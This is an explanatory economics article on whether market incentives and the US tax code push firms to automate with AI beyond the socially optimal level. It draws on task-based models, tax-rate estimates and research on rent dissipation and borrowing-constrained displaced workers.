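# Can market incentives push firms to deploy AI beyond the socially optimal level?

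## What it means for firms to deploy more AI than is good for society

A firm deploys artificial intelligence (AI) when it uses the technology in its own work or products, as distinct from developing it. Much of this deployment is automation, in which AI takes over tasks that people did before. Managers decide whether to deploy AI by comparing their firm's own costs and revenues, and economists have tended to trust the result. *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) describes the common view that adoption is beneficial even if it holds down some people's wages, and that governments should address the harm through redistribution and training. A growing body of work argues instead that firms responding sensibly to the prices they face can automate past the point at which society as a whole stops gaining.

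In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites the case, along with chief executive Jack Dorsey's explanation that AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. Block's managers can work out from their own accounts whether the cut is profitable, but working out whether it is good for society means also counting its effects on everyone else.

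### Private and social gain

The private gain from automating a task is what the firm saves. The social gain is the sum of the gains and losses to everyone affected, including the firm. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) explains the difference with the textbook case of pollution, in which a factory owner counts the direct costs of production but not the health care bills of people downwind, and so produces too much. Economists call a cost or benefit an externality when it falls on someone other than the decider and is not reflected in the price. Automation can create the same kind of gap between private and social gain.

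For example, an employer might pay $30 an hour for a task that the worker would do for $24 and an AI system could do for $28. Switching to AI saves the firm $2 an hour, but society loses $4, because it spends $28 worth of computing, electricity and engineering to free an hour of labor worth $24. The $4 is also the difference between the firm's $2 gain and the worker's $6 loss, since her job paid $6 an hour more than her next best option was worth to her. If $3 of the $30 was tax, the worker and the treasury lose $3 each, and the total loss is still $4.

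That $6 is the labor wedge, the gap between what a worker costs the employer and the least she would accept to do the job. Taxes on wages create part of it. The rest comes from frictions that hold pay above the worker's minimum, such as bargaining between workers and firms, or employers paying extra to get better effort. (Acemoglu and colleagues use "wedge" only for the frictions, but in their model frictions and labor taxes distort employment in similar ways.) The same conflict arises at any AI cost between $24 and $30. Below $24 the firm and society both gain from the switch, and above $30 the firm has no reason to switch.

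The employer and worker might avoid this outcome by agreeing on a wage of $27, which would undercut the AI system and still leave the worker $3 better off than losing the job. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that private bargains can remove externalities, and Helbling lists what they need: clear property rights, low transaction costs, and no hidden information. The source of the wedge matters too. If the whole $6 is tax, the worker already takes home only $24 and has nothing to concede. If the employer pays extra to secure effort, a pay cut may cost more in lost effort than it saves in wages.

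The example rests on two assumptions. The first is that the freed hour is worth $24, which is right if the worker ends up without a job, or in one she values no more than her time. If she moves straight into another job where her hour produces $30 of output, society gets $30 of work for $28, and the firm's decision is good for society too. The conflict therefore depends on automation reducing employment or pushing people into worse jobs. The second assumption is that $28 is the true cost of the AI. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, study AI as an input whose seller may have market power, and such a seller can reverse the result. If the system uses $20 of resources but sells for $31, the employer keeps the worker and society forgoes a $4 gain.

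### The task model and its threshold

Economists mostly use a task-based model to get from one task to a whole economy. The approach dates back to Zeira's work in 1998, and Acemoglu and Restrepo developed it from 2018 on. In the version that Acemoglu and colleagues use, production consists of a continuous range of tasks, numbered from 0 to 1. Either labor or capital (here, AI) can do any of them, but not equally well. A(x) is how much of task x an hour of labor produces, and B(x) is how much a unit of capital produces. The model orders tasks so that the ratio A(x)/B(x) rises with x, so AI has its greatest relative advantage near 0 and people have theirs near 1.

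Firms pay a wage w for labor and a rental price R for capital, and they automate task x when capital does it at least as cheaply, which means R/B(x) ≤ w/A(x). Because A(x)/B(x) rises with x, capital does every task up to a threshold θ and people do every task beyond it.

When AI gets cheaper, firms use it more intensively in tasks they have already automated. This helps workers because their tasks complement the automated ones. Firms also move θ to the right, automating tasks that people did. The dispute over excessive automation is about where firms set θ.

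At the threshold θ, AI costs the firm almost the same as a person, because if AI were still clearly cheaper there, the firm would have automated more tasks. Automating the marginal task, the last one the firm chooses to automate, therefore saves it almost nothing, but the cost to others does not shrink along with the saving. The table keeps the $30 employer and the $24 worker and varies the cost of the AI.

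| Cost of AI per hour | Firm's gain from automating | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | $20 | $14 |
| $20 | $10 | $4 |
| $24 | $6 | $0 |
| $28 | $2 | −$4 |
| $29.90 | $0.10 | −$5.90 |

Society loses the most on the tasks where firms gain the least from using AI, so even a small uncounted cost leads to some overshoot. If that cost were ten cents instead of six dollars, using AI on tasks where it saves less than ten cents would still be a net loss. For the same reason, firms would lose little by cutting back slightly. If they gave up only the tasks on which AI costs between $29 and $30, they would lose about 50 cents an hour on average and spare others $6. In Acemoglu and colleagues' terms, a small cut in automation from the level firms choose has a second-order cost and, where employment is already too low, a first-order benefit.

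Acemoglu and Restrepo use the term "so-so" automation for automation that displaces workers but saves little. Automating tasks at the threshold fits this description by definition. In Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, Acemoglu gives self-checkout tills and airlines' automated phone menus as examples.

Automation can benefit society overall even when firms do too much of it. Suppose there are thirty one-hour tasks, all with the $30 employer and the $24 worker, and AI costs are spread evenly from $10 to $40. Firms automate twenty tasks, but the best number for society is fourteen. Automating those fourteen gains society $98, and automating the other six loses $18, for a net gain of $80. Over-automation is the amount by which firms exceed the best level, which here is six tasks.

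The marginal-task argument can fail when the available technology, rather than its cost, sets the threshold for automation, as Acemoglu and colleagues concede in a footnote. This limit may matter more for AI than for earlier machines. Suppose an AI system cannot do a task at all until a new version appears, and then does it for $3 an hour. Automating the last task then saves the firm $27 an hour and society $21, so society still gains despite the $6 wedge. The argument applies where the cost of AI is close to the cost of the worker.

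Firms can also automate part of a task. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) and most of this literature assign each task entirely to AI or to people, whereas *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) treats automation as a continuum within each task. Further gains in accuracy become steeply more expensive, so a firm stops where the next improvement would cost more than the labor it saves and leaves the rest of the task to people. At that point the firm is again nearly indifferent to the last increment of accuracy, so the same reasoning applies to it.

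### Too many tasks, too fast, or the wrong kind

A threshold too far to the right means that firms have automated too many tasks, and would have done so even if everyone had unlimited time to adjust. Automation can also reach the right level too fast. In the model in *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024), the government should not tax automation in the long run, but should slow it while displaced workers find new occupations. Calibrated to the United States, the model gives automation a half-life (roughly, the time it takes to get halfway to its final level) of 16 years if firms decide alone and 22 years at the optimum.

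The third possibility is that developers focus on AI that replaces people when AI that creates new work for them would do more good. A firm choosing from the products on sale cannot correct that. Evidence on this is thin. Acemoglu and Restrepo, in work summarized by the labor research institute IZA, found no definitive proof that money is going to the wrong kind of AI, but also no compelling reason to expect an efficient balance.

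Each of these claims needs a benchmark, and researchers choose different ones. Beraja and Zorzi compare the market with a government that can tax automation but cannot fully compensate displaced workers, and they deliberately exclude any preference for equality. One of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's two benchmarks is the automation rate that would maximize the combined profits of all firms, with no weight on workers. An economy could exceed one benchmark but not another.

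### When a price change is a real loss

A loss to workers is not always a loss to society. Suppose the employer in the example never buys the AI system but uses the threat of it to cut pay from $30 to $27. The worker loses $3, the employer gains $3, and the same person does the same work. Economists call this a pecuniary externality, a side effect that reaches other people only through prices. The pay cut may be unfair, and some economists would tax automation on grounds of fairness, but society as a whole loses nothing, whereas in the original example it loses $4 an hour.

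Price changes cause waste when the people who gain and lose from them cannot trade risk with each other. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, showed this with a small model economy in which two groups make different goods under random conditions and nobody can buy insurance. Each person chooses the best production plan given the prices, yet everyone would be better off if all of them had planned differently. People take too little risk in one of the paper's numerical cases and too much in the other. Missing insurance is thus a reason to doubt the market outcome, but it is not enough by itself to determine whether firms automate too much or too little.

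Greenwald and Stiglitz, in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, generalized the point by showing that in such economies, taxes that could make some people better off and nobody worse off almost always exist. This result covers so much of the economy that it gives no special reason to single out AI, but Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) give one in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. In an ideal market, people would insure themselves before knowing whether they would become workers or innovators, and their contracts would require the winners from AI to compensate the losers. No such contracts exist, partly because nobody can write a policy against an invention not yet described, and once the threat is clear, the premium is too high.

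Borrowing limits work in a similar way, and the direction is clearer. Suppose a displaced worker is so short of cash that she would give up $1.30 next year for $1 today, while the firm values $1 today the same as $1.05 next year. If the firm automated a little later, she would keep some pay now in exchange for less later, and both could gain at any rate between $1.05 and $1.30, but no market lets them make that deal. Beraja and Zorzi's case for slowing automation rests on this difference in how workers and firms value money now and later.

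### Correcting the price

The standard remedy for an externality dates from 1920, when the British economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters by an amount equal to the harm they do to others. In the example, that harm is the worker's loss of $6 an hour, not the $4 left after subtracting the firm's gain. A $6 tax on using AI for the task raises the cost of AI from $28 to $34, so the firm keeps the worker. An AI system that costs $20 would cost $26 with the tax, and the firm would still switch, as it should. With the tax, the firm switches only if AI costs less than $24 before tax, instead of $30.

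A $10 charge would also do harm, because it would block every system costing between $20 and $24, all of which would benefit society. The government could reach the correct $24 cutoff without a charge by cutting taxes on the job or subsidizing it until the worker costs the employer $24. Acemoglu and colleagues prove more generally that if taxes on labor and capital are at their best levels, firms' own automation decisions are best too, and a separate automation tax serves no purpose. Their proof assumes that labor market frictions are equal across tasks and leaves aside harms unrelated to the wage, such as accidents.

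Economists who think firms deploy too much AI disagree about which cost firms leave out of their decisions. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the US tax system favors capital over labor, so firms replace people they would have kept under better tax rates. A second argument is that firms ignore what workers lose with a job, which may be pay above their next best option or the means to get through a period without income. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that laid-off workers are also customers, and that each firm bears only a fraction of the spending lost through its own layoffs. Others point to accidents and similar harms to outsiders, for which the firm may never have to pay. The opposing argument is that firms deploy AI too slowly, because adopting it also produces benefits they cannot charge for, such as data that other producers learn from. In *Data-Driven Automation*, however, whether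 firms automate too much or too little depends on how easily one task can substitute for another.

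## The case that taxes favor AI over workers

Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that taxes take a quarter or more of what a US employer spends on a worker, but only about a twentieth of the return on software or equipment that could do the same job. Managers compare costs that include these taxes, so they may choose the machine even where the worker would cost society less. This argument holds even if employers are careful and the harms of automation are known. The government creates the distortion and could remove it by changing the tax rates. Acemoglu and colleagues see this as an advantage because firms would still make their own automation decisions, without the artificial encouragement.

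### Measuring the two rates

An effective tax rate is the share of a wage or a return that goes to all taxes combined, after deductions. For labor, Acemoglu and colleagues measure the gap between what the employer spends and what the worker gets. Payroll taxes take 15.3 percent of salary. Income tax takes about 10 percent, the average for people outside the top 5 percent of earners, which they use because middle earners hold most of the jobs at risk from automation. Benefits such as health insurance are untaxed, but studies suggest that workers value a dollar of them at only about 65 cents, so the other 35 cents counts toward the gap. Together, these give an effective tax rate on labor of 25.5 percent.

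The higher estimate of 33.5 percent also counts the government support people lose when they take a job. Between 2010 and 2016, each person who stopped working cost the government about $4,900 a year in benefits and other programs, so losing that support amounts to a further tax of roughly 8 percent of average pay.

Capital has no single tax either. A corporation pays tax on its profits, and its investors then pay personal tax on dividends, capital gains or interest. The effective rate is the gap between the return a firm earns on an investment and the return its investors keep. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate this rate separately for ordinary corporations and for "pass-through" businesses, whose owners pay personal income tax on the profits instead of corporate tax. They also distinguish between investment funded by shareholders and investment funded by borrowing, then average the results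 by each type's share of investment. For corporate tax, they use what companies actually paid, which fell from 35 percent of profits in 2000 to 17.5 percent in 2018.

On this measure, the tax rate on software and equipment fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to about 10 percent in the 2010s and about 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform, while the rate on labor stayed near 25.5 percent. About half of the fall came from depreciation rules, which determine when a firm may deduct the cost of what it buys.

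### What full expensing does

A firm normally deducts the cost of a machine over several years. Since 2002 Congress has let firms deduct part or all of the cost early, starting with 30 percent in the first year, then mostly 50 percent from 2008 to 2017, and 100 percent from 2018. Deducting the whole cost in the first year is known as expensing, or 100 percent bonus depreciation. Under the 2017 law, the share was to drop by 20 points a year from 2023 and reach zero in 2027, but the 2025 tax law restored 100 percent permanently (Congressional Research Service, *Marginal Effective Tax Rates*, 2025). The restored rule covers eligible property that firms acquire after January 19, 2025 (IRS guidance, 2026).

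Suppose a corporation taxed at 21 percent buys a $100 server. Deducting the full price at once saves it $21 in tax, so the server costs it $79. The government later takes 21 percent of what the server earns, which leaves the corporation 79 percent of the earnings for 79 percent of the price. Its rate of return is the same as if there were no corporate tax, and only the taxes on its investors remain.

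Borrowing can turn the tax into a subsidy, because the firm also deducts the interest. Batchelder (2026), in *Expensing—Not Worth the Expense*, points out that investments that lose money before tax can make money after it. For example, a $100 asset that never wears out might earn $5 a year when loans cost 6 percent. Without taxes, a firm that borrowed to buy it would lose $1 a year. With expensing, the firm borrows only $79 and pays $4.74 a year in interest, or $3.74 after the deduction. It keeps $3.95 of the earnings after tax, which leaves it about 20 cents ahead.

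The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) estimates the tax on the next dollar of investment. For a corporation with a typical mix of debt and shareholders' money, the 2025 law cut the rate on equipment from 10.8 to 3.3 percent and the rate on off-the-shelf software from 20.2 to 1.8 percent. Equipment that a corporation buys entirely with debt faces a rate of minus 21.2 percent. These figures come from a different model and don't continue Acemoglu and colleagues' series, but they suggest that the gap between taxes on labor and capital is at least as wide now as when those researchers wrote.

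Much of the benefit goes to companies building AI infrastructure. Faler (2026), in *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives*, reports that corporate tax payments are falling while profits soar, in large part because spending on chips, data centers and power supplies qualifies for the 2025 tax breaks. Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* adds that the deduction for interest subsidizes borrowing to build data centers. An employer that rents AI from one of these companies gains from expensing only as far as the company passes the saving on in its prices. The employer simply deducts the rental fee, as it deducts wages. (That wages are already fully deductible is one reason why Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, thinks that comparing 25 percent with 5 percent is misleading.)

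### The best taxes, and what to do without them

To judge whether the gap is too wide, Acemoglu and colleagues add a government to the task model. It must raise a fixed amount of revenue from taxes on labor and capital, and the best rates are those that leave households best off. They follow from two formulas, in which t is the tax rate:

Capital: t/(1 − t) = m/e

Labor: t/(1 − t) = m/e − (1 − m)q

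Here e is the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which people supply more labor or capital when they keep 1 percent more of what it earns. The tax should be lower when supply responds more. The number m, between 0 and 1, reflects how much an additional dollar of public revenue is worth. The last term, which appears only for labor, contains q, the part of the labor wedge that comes from frictions such as bargaining. These frictions already hold employment too low, and a lower tax on labor offsets them.

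For labor, Acemoglu and colleagues set e at 0.7, in line with studies of how hours respond to taxes. For capital they use 0.65, based on studies of European wealth taxes, though several economists who discussed the paper thought capital responds much more. They set q at 0.15 because workers who lose their jobs tend to suffer a lasting drop in earnings of 5 to 25 percent. The best tax rates they report imply that m is about 0.236. For capital, 0.236 divided by 0.65 is 0.363, which gives a tax rate of 26.65 percent. For labor, 0.236 divided by 0.7 is 0.337, which would give a rate of about 25 percent, but the friction term subtracts 0.115 from 0.337 and lowers the rate to 18.22 percent. The best rate is higher on capital than on labor mainly because only labor has this friction. The actual US system taxes labor more than capital, and by their test it is biased against labor even if q is zero.

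At these rates there is no reason to interfere with automation, because the lower labor tax offsets the frictions that would otherwise lead firms to replace too many workers.

When the labor tax is too high and the capital tax too low, employment is below its best level, and a small cut in automation makes society better off. Tax revenue also rises, because returning a task to a person replaces a lightly taxed input with a heavily taxed one.

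If Congress will not cut labor taxes below some floor, an automation tax is better than a higher tax on all capital. An automation tax is a surcharge on capital only in tasks beyond a chosen threshold. A higher tax on all capital would discourage firms from replacing people in marginal tasks, but it would also make machines more expensive in tasks that they do far better than people, where using more machines helps workers. With an automation tax, the government can leave the tax on other capital alone, or even cut it. An automation tax also helps if the government has trouble raising taxes on capital, for instance because capital would leave the country. The paper's discussants doubted that a tax office could tell which tasks lie beyond the threshold.

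The table gives the results when Acemoglu and colleagues fit the model to the US economy. Employment and welfare are changes relative to the tax system of the 2010s, when the rate on software and equipment was still 10 percent. θ is the threshold up to which firms automate.

| Policy | Tax on labor | Tax on capital | Automation tax | θ | Employment | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes of the 2010s | 25.5% | 10% | none | 0.276 | – | – |
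| Best taxes | 18.22% | 26.65% | none | 0.265 | +4.02% | +0.38% |
| Automation tax only | 25.5% | 10% | 10.15% | 0.267 | +1.14% | +0.09% |
| Automation tax, lower capital tax | 25.5% | 8.39% | 12.9% | 0.265 | +1.59% | +0.14% |
| Automation tax, lower labor tax | 24.89% | 10% | 13.07% | 0.264 | +1.96% | +0.18% |

With an automation tax of 10.15 percent, a firm automates a task only if doing so cuts the task's cost by more than 10.15 percent. An employer who pays a worker $30 an hour would switch to AI only if it cost less than about $27 for the same work. Output falls by only 0.1 percent, because automating the tasks that stay with workers would have saved little.

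The model's level of automation is 0.276, higher than the 0.265 it would be under the best taxes. Acemoglu and colleagues caution that the size of this over-automation means little by itself, and translate closing the gap into 3.3 percent fewer workers displaced by automation. The automation tax alone closes most of the gap but produces little more than a quarter of the employment gain from the best taxes. Most of that gain therefore seems to come from making labor cheaper in general rather than from reversing automation.

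The welfare gain is also much smaller than the employment gain. An increase of 0.38 percent of consumption is worth about $230 a year to a household that spends $60,000. People who take the new jobs give up time they valued, so each job adds only the difference between its output and the value of that time. This difference shrinks as taxes approach their best levels. If the labor rate starts at 33.5 percent, the same reform raises employment by 6.07 percent and welfare by 0.81 percent. The gains also grow if people acquire more skills when they keep more of their pay. In that version, the best rates are 16.90 percent on labor and 29.21 percent on capital, and welfare rises by 0.59 percent.

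### Why the labor side of the gap matters more

At a tax rate of 25.5 percent, an employer pays about $134 for each $100 the worker keeps. At the best rate of 18.22 percent, the employer would pay about $122, or 9 percent less. The tax has this much effect because it applies to everything the employer spends on the worker.

A tax on capital applies only to the return, which is a small part of what hardware costs. If hardware loses 20 percent of its value each year and must return 6 percent to investors after tax, each $100 of it costs $20 a year in lost value plus a pre-tax return large enough to leave investors $6. At a 5 percent tax rate, that return is $6.32 and the yearly cost is 26.3 percent of the purchase price. At 25.5 percent, the same rate as for labor, the return is $8.05 and the yearly cost is 28.1 percent. The yearly cost rises by less than 7 percent even though the tax rate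 is five times as high. If the hardware lost 40 percent of its value a year, the increase would be less than 4 percent.

Congressional Research Service estimates of the 2025 law show the same thing. The law cut the tax rate on corporate equipment by more than two-thirds, yet the yearly cost of using that equipment fell by only 2.5 percent, and the cost of using software fell by 1.7 percent. Most of the yearly cost of using a short-lived asset is its rapid loss of value, which the tax change does not affect.

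So closing the gap only by raising the tax on capital would change few decisions. Suppose an AI system can do the $134 employee's work for $125, all of it for hardware. Raising the tax rate on the hardware from 5 to 25.5 percent brings the price to about $133, and the employer still replaces her. Cutting the labor rate to 18.22 percent brings her cost down to $122 if her take-home pay stays at $100, and the employer keeps her. Workers might receive part of the tax cut as higher pay, which would weaken the effect.

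In their simulations, Acemoglu and colleagues give capital taxes more weight than is probably right for AI. They assume that capital in general loses 5.5 percent of its value a year, although their tax calculations use 13.9 percent for equipment and 23.4 percent for software. If an asset loses only 5.5 percent a year, raising the tax rate from 5 to 25.5 percent would add about 15 percent to its yearly cost.

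### The cost of creating a job

Labor tax cuts are expensive because wages make up more than half of national income. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore compare policies that cost the government the same amount. They start from the tax system of 2000, which taxed capital at 20 percent, and simulate the cuts that lowered that rate to 10 percent by the mid-2010s. In the simulation, these cuts reduce revenue by 10.49 percent and raise employment by 1.01 percent, which costs $162,851 per job. Including the 2017 reform raises the cost to $169,857 per job.

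Using the same revenue to cut the labor tax from 25.5 to 21.09 percent would have raised employment by 3.56 percent, at a cost of $45,954 per job. The capital tax cuts created few jobs partly because they also led firms to automate more tasks, whereas cheaper labor leads firms to automate fewer.

Another simulation shows how much of the difference comes from displacement. It cuts the capital tax further, to 8.58 percent, but adds an automation tax of 11.42 percent. Each job then costs $67,316, less than half as much as under the actual cuts. Jobs cost least, at $32,378 each, when both taxes are set at their best levels, which would mean nearly abolishing the payroll tax and raising the capital tax. All these figures come from the model, and studies of firms and regions that benefited from past tax breaks have mostly found that employment held steady or rose.

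### Which AI gets developed

If taxes encourage firms to replace workers, they may also encourage research into AI that replaces workers, because developers invest in products that they expect firms to buy. That research may take the place of work on technology that gives people new tasks. Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to cover the choice between these two kinds of technology. They assume that developers receive only part of the value of what they create, which leaves them too little reason to depart from the kind of technology that they inherited.

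Correcting the taxes may not be enough. If decades of cheap capital have pushed research toward automation, developers will tend to continue in that direction even after the tax rates are fixed. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate how large this effect is, but they compare it to a problem in climate policy. If polluting technologies have a long head start, a carbon tax alone is not enough, and governments should also subsidize clean research. By analogy, a government might subsidize technology that creates new tasks and discourage further automation research for a time.

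*How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (MIT Stone Center, 2026) applies the argument to current AI development, which it describes as aimed at replacing people in many tasks. It attributes that aim largely to industry leaders' vision and treats tax reform as necessary but not sufficient to change it.

Tax support for research does not itself favor automation. The Congressional Research Service puts the tax rate on corporate research and development at minus 47.2 percent, which is a large subsidy, but developers can claim it for tools that assist workers as well as tools that replace them. Any tilt toward automation must come from what customers will pay, and an employer will pay more for a system that removes a $134 cost than for one that removes a $122 cost.

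## The case that firms ignore the costs of lost jobs

Even if Congress taxed labor and capital at the best rates that Acemoglu and colleagues calculate, firms might still automate too much, because those rates correct only for labor market frictions that are equally large in every job. A firm's accounts also leave out how displaced workers get by until they are established in new work, whatever the tax rates are.

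### Jobs that pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere

Some jobs pay people more than any other employer would. Economists call the excess a rent. Licensing rules can create rents, as can the bargaining and extra pay to motivate effort that lie behind the labor wedge. Extra pay for dangerous work is not a rent, because it compensates for the danger. Nor is high pay for a scarce skill, because other employers would match it.

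*Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) adds rents to the task model. In this version everyone who loses a job finds another, so the damage comes from worse jobs, not unemployment. Suppose the $30 worker's next best job pays $24, with no rent in it, and the $28 AI system can do either job equally well. Firms will use it to replace her in the $30 job but won't use it for the $24 job, and society loses $4 an hour as before.

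Acemoglu and Restrepo prove that this pattern holds generally. Even if new technology suits high-rent and low-rent tasks equally, the tasks firms choose to automate pay higher rents than average, because replacing a better-paid worker saves more. They call the result rent dissipation. Part of the firm's saving is a real reduction in production costs, and the rest is pay the worker used to receive.

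Automating overpaid jobs can make an economy less efficient. An employer who has to pay $30 an hour hires only as long as another hour of work brings in at least $30. The last hour of work in that job therefore produces $30, while the last hour in the $24 job produces $24. High-rent jobs already employ too few people, and automation moves more people out of them.

This argument depends on pay being sticky, because a worker who could offer to stay for less would keep her job. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat rents as fixed, though their results require only that pay does not fall far enough to save the job. They make an exception for workplaces where workers and firms bargain over the number of jobs as well as pay, and so arrive at an efficient number. Automating a job that pays extra because it is dangerous or unpleasant is also not wasteful, since the government would want that job automated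 too.

### What rent dissipation cost between 1980 and 2016

To test the theory, Acemoglu and Restrepo divide the US workforce into 500 groups by education, gender, age, ethnicity and immigrant status. For each group they estimate task displacement, the share of its 1980 work that machines and software had taken over by 2016. They estimate more displacement in industries where robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery account for more of the fall in workers' share of the industry's income, and they assign more of each industry's displacement to the groups that did more of its routine work. By this measure, groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20 percent of their tasks, while people with postgraduate degrees lost few.

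After adjusting for gender, education and the growth of different industries, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that a group's wages fell by about 20 percent relative to other groups for each 10 percentage points of displacement. Part of that fall would have happened even if workers had earned no rents, because more people were competing for fewer tasks. They use two methods to separate this effect from the loss of rents.

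The simpler way compares people within a group. The lowest-paid members have no rents to lose, so their wages fall only as much as the group's going rate, while better-paid members can lose their rents as well. For each 10 points of displacement, wages fell by about 16 percent between the 5th and 40th percentiles of a group, and by 25 to 30 percent between the 70th and 90th. At the 99th percentile wages fell about as little as at the bottom, as the theory predicts if firms could not automate some of the best jobs. Using the 30th percentile as the going rate, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 15.3 percentage points of the average fall to the going rate and 3.7 to lost rents. If a group lost 10 percent of its tasks and 3.7 percent of its pay in rents, the jobs it lost must have paid about 37 percent more than the going rate.

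The other way is to estimate how much rent each kind of job pays, hold that estimate fixed, and measure how far each group moved from high-rent to low-rent jobs. One estimate comes from pay gaps between industries and occupations, and another from how much pay people lose when they are laid off and find new work. Two more come from quit rates, because people seldom leave a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere. Quit rates also help distinguish rent from danger pay, which gives workers no special reason to stay.

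| Evidence | Extra pay in the jobs lost to automation |
|---|---|
| Larger wage falls among a group's better-paid members | 37% |
| The same, adjusted for job quality | 28% |
| Pay gaps between industries and occupations | 39% |
| Pay that laid-off workers lose in their next job | 20% |
| Quits to another job | 28% |
| Quits into unemployment | 45% |

Acemoglu and Restrepo's central estimate of this wage premium is 35 percent, which means a worker earns $135 where similar people earn $100 on average. They assume that automation cuts the cost of a task by about 30 percent, so a machine would do her work for $94.50. The firm saves $40.50 and she loses her $35 premium, which leaves a net gain to society of $5.50. Her loss, known as rent dissipation, cancels 86 percent of the firm's saving.

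The full calculation, which also tracks how displaced workers compete with other groups, gives a similar answer. Cost savings from automation would have raised productivity by 3 percent between 1980 and 2016, but moving people out of high-rent jobs offset 2.7 points of that gain, or 90 percent. The loss would offset 60 percent of the gain if the rent was 20 percent, and would exceed it slightly if the rent was 50 percent. On the central estimate, automation raised the average real wage by 0.5 percent, compared with 4.5 percent if no job had paid a rent. For men without a college degree, it lowered real wages by 8 percent, compared with 2.4 percent without rents.

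These results depend heavily on the 30 percent cost saving, which comes from studies of industrial robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo apply it to all automation because they have no comparable figures for software. With a rent of 35 percent, society breaks even when the machine is 26 percent cheaper than the worker, so a 30 percent saving leaves only a small gain. If an AI system did the $135 job for $54, the firm would save $81 and society would gain $46.

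The estimates also come from comparing groups, so anything else that hurt the same groups over those 36 years could be mistaken for an effect of automation. The researchers reduce this risk by adjusting for how many of each group worked in manufacturing. They also assume that firms automated only routine tasks, while AI can do many nonroutine ones. Still, one finding suggests that the mechanism could carry over to AI. The jobs that college graduates lost to automation paid about as much extra, in percentage terms, as the jobs that other workers lost, though graduates lost far fewer of them.

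### Whether workers still have rents to lose

Lawrence Katz, a Harvard economist who commented on Acemoglu and colleagues' tax paper, objected that workers' bargaining power has fallen, which shrinks the labor wedge. If firms no longer pay much above the going rate, they gain little by automating jobs to avoid that premium.

The evidence for the decline is strong, and Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers collected much of it in the same issue of the *Brookings Papers on Economic Activity* (2020). Private-sector union membership fell from more than a third of workers in the 1950s to 6 percent. Since the 1980s, the extra pay that large firms offer has shrunk by about a third, and so has the spread of pay between industries for similar workers. Rents fell from 12 percent of the net output of US nonfinancial corporations in the early 1980s to 6 percent in the 2010s, by the measure in VoxEU's *Declining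 worker power versus rising monopoly power*.

Automation may itself have caused some of this decline. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that it accounts for between a third and two-thirds of the differences in how far groups of workers moved out of high-rent jobs. Stansbury and Summers give technology a smaller role and put more weight on weaker labor laws and shareholder pressure to cut labor costs. They point out that union membership fell at similar rates in industries with and without foreign competition, and that it fell much further in the United States than in many other countries with access to the same machines.

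The cause matters because a pay cut only moves money from the worker to the firm and gives the firm less reason to automate the job, whereas automating the job reduces society's output. Acemoglu and Restrepo's second method guards against confusing the two because it holds each job's rent fixed and counts only people's movement between jobs.

Katz's point therefore weakens the case about future automation more than the account of past automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo find signs, which they call suggestive but not conclusive, that rent dissipation was stronger early in the period they study, as one would expect if firms automated the highest-rent jobs first. But a worker's loss of a smaller rent can still offset much of a firm's small saving. If the $135 worker's rent had halved, she would earn $117.50. A machine that cost 30 percent less would save the firm $35.25, and her loss of $17.50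 would offset about half of that.

A loss of bargaining power among workers also does not necessarily shrink the wedge. An employer that dominates a local job market can hold pay below what its workers produce, but to attract one more person it may have to raise pay for everyone. The next hire then costs it more than the wage, which gives it more reason to automate. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that such power acts like a tax on hiring and encourages excessive automation, just as workers' rents do. Where employers' power has grown as unions have shrunk, the wedge it creates may have replaced the one created by rents. The part of the wedge that comes from taxes remains in either case.

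### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

The second mechanism would operate even without rents. Beraja and Zorzi's basic model assumes that every worker earns exactly what her last hour adds to output and that no taxes favor machines. Firms in the model still automate too much because workers take time to change occupations and have difficulty borrowing while they do.

The model has two occupations, and firms can automate only one. Automation lowers pay in that occupation. It raises pay in the other because the economy needs both kinds of output and now has more of the first. Displaced workers want to move to the better-paid occupation but only occasionally get the chance. Some are unemployed or retraining for a time during the move, and all permanently lose some productivity because part of their old skill is useless in the new job.

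A displaced worker's income therefore drops and later partly recovers, a pattern also found in studies of laid-off workers. She expects to earn more in a few years and would like to borrow against that income, but lenders do not let her, so she has to live on what she earns now. She values a dollar today far more than a dollar in five years.

The firm compares costs now with profits later at the market interest rate, which reflects the preferences of people who are not short of money. In the model these are the workers in the other occupation, and in reality they are mostly wealthy shareholders. (Beraja and Zorzi note that the richest 10 percent of US households hold close to 90 percent of corporate equity, and that putting workers on company boards could weaken this mechanism.) Much of the gain from automation arrives late, because output keeps rising as people move to jobs where their work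 is now worth more. A patient owner will accept costs today for a gain in ten years. The displaced worker bears part of those costs when she can least afford them, and the firm does not count her losses.

If the firm automated slightly less, the displaced worker would have more income early on, and the firm would lose almost nothing because the marginal task adds almost nothing to its profit.

Both frictions are necessary for this result. If people could change occupations instantly, a displaced worker would take a permanent pay cut immediately and have no reason to borrow against a recovery. If she could borrow freely, she would spread her income over the years and weigh future income against present income as the firm does. In either case the firm's choice would be efficient, though not necessarily fair.

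### Efficiency and equality as separate reasons

A government might slow automation simply because displaced workers are poorer than other people and it cares about inequality. Earlier economists who favored taxing automation mostly made this argument, and they accepted that the tax would reduce output somewhat. Beraja and Zorzi ask whether a government with no preference for equality would still intervene.

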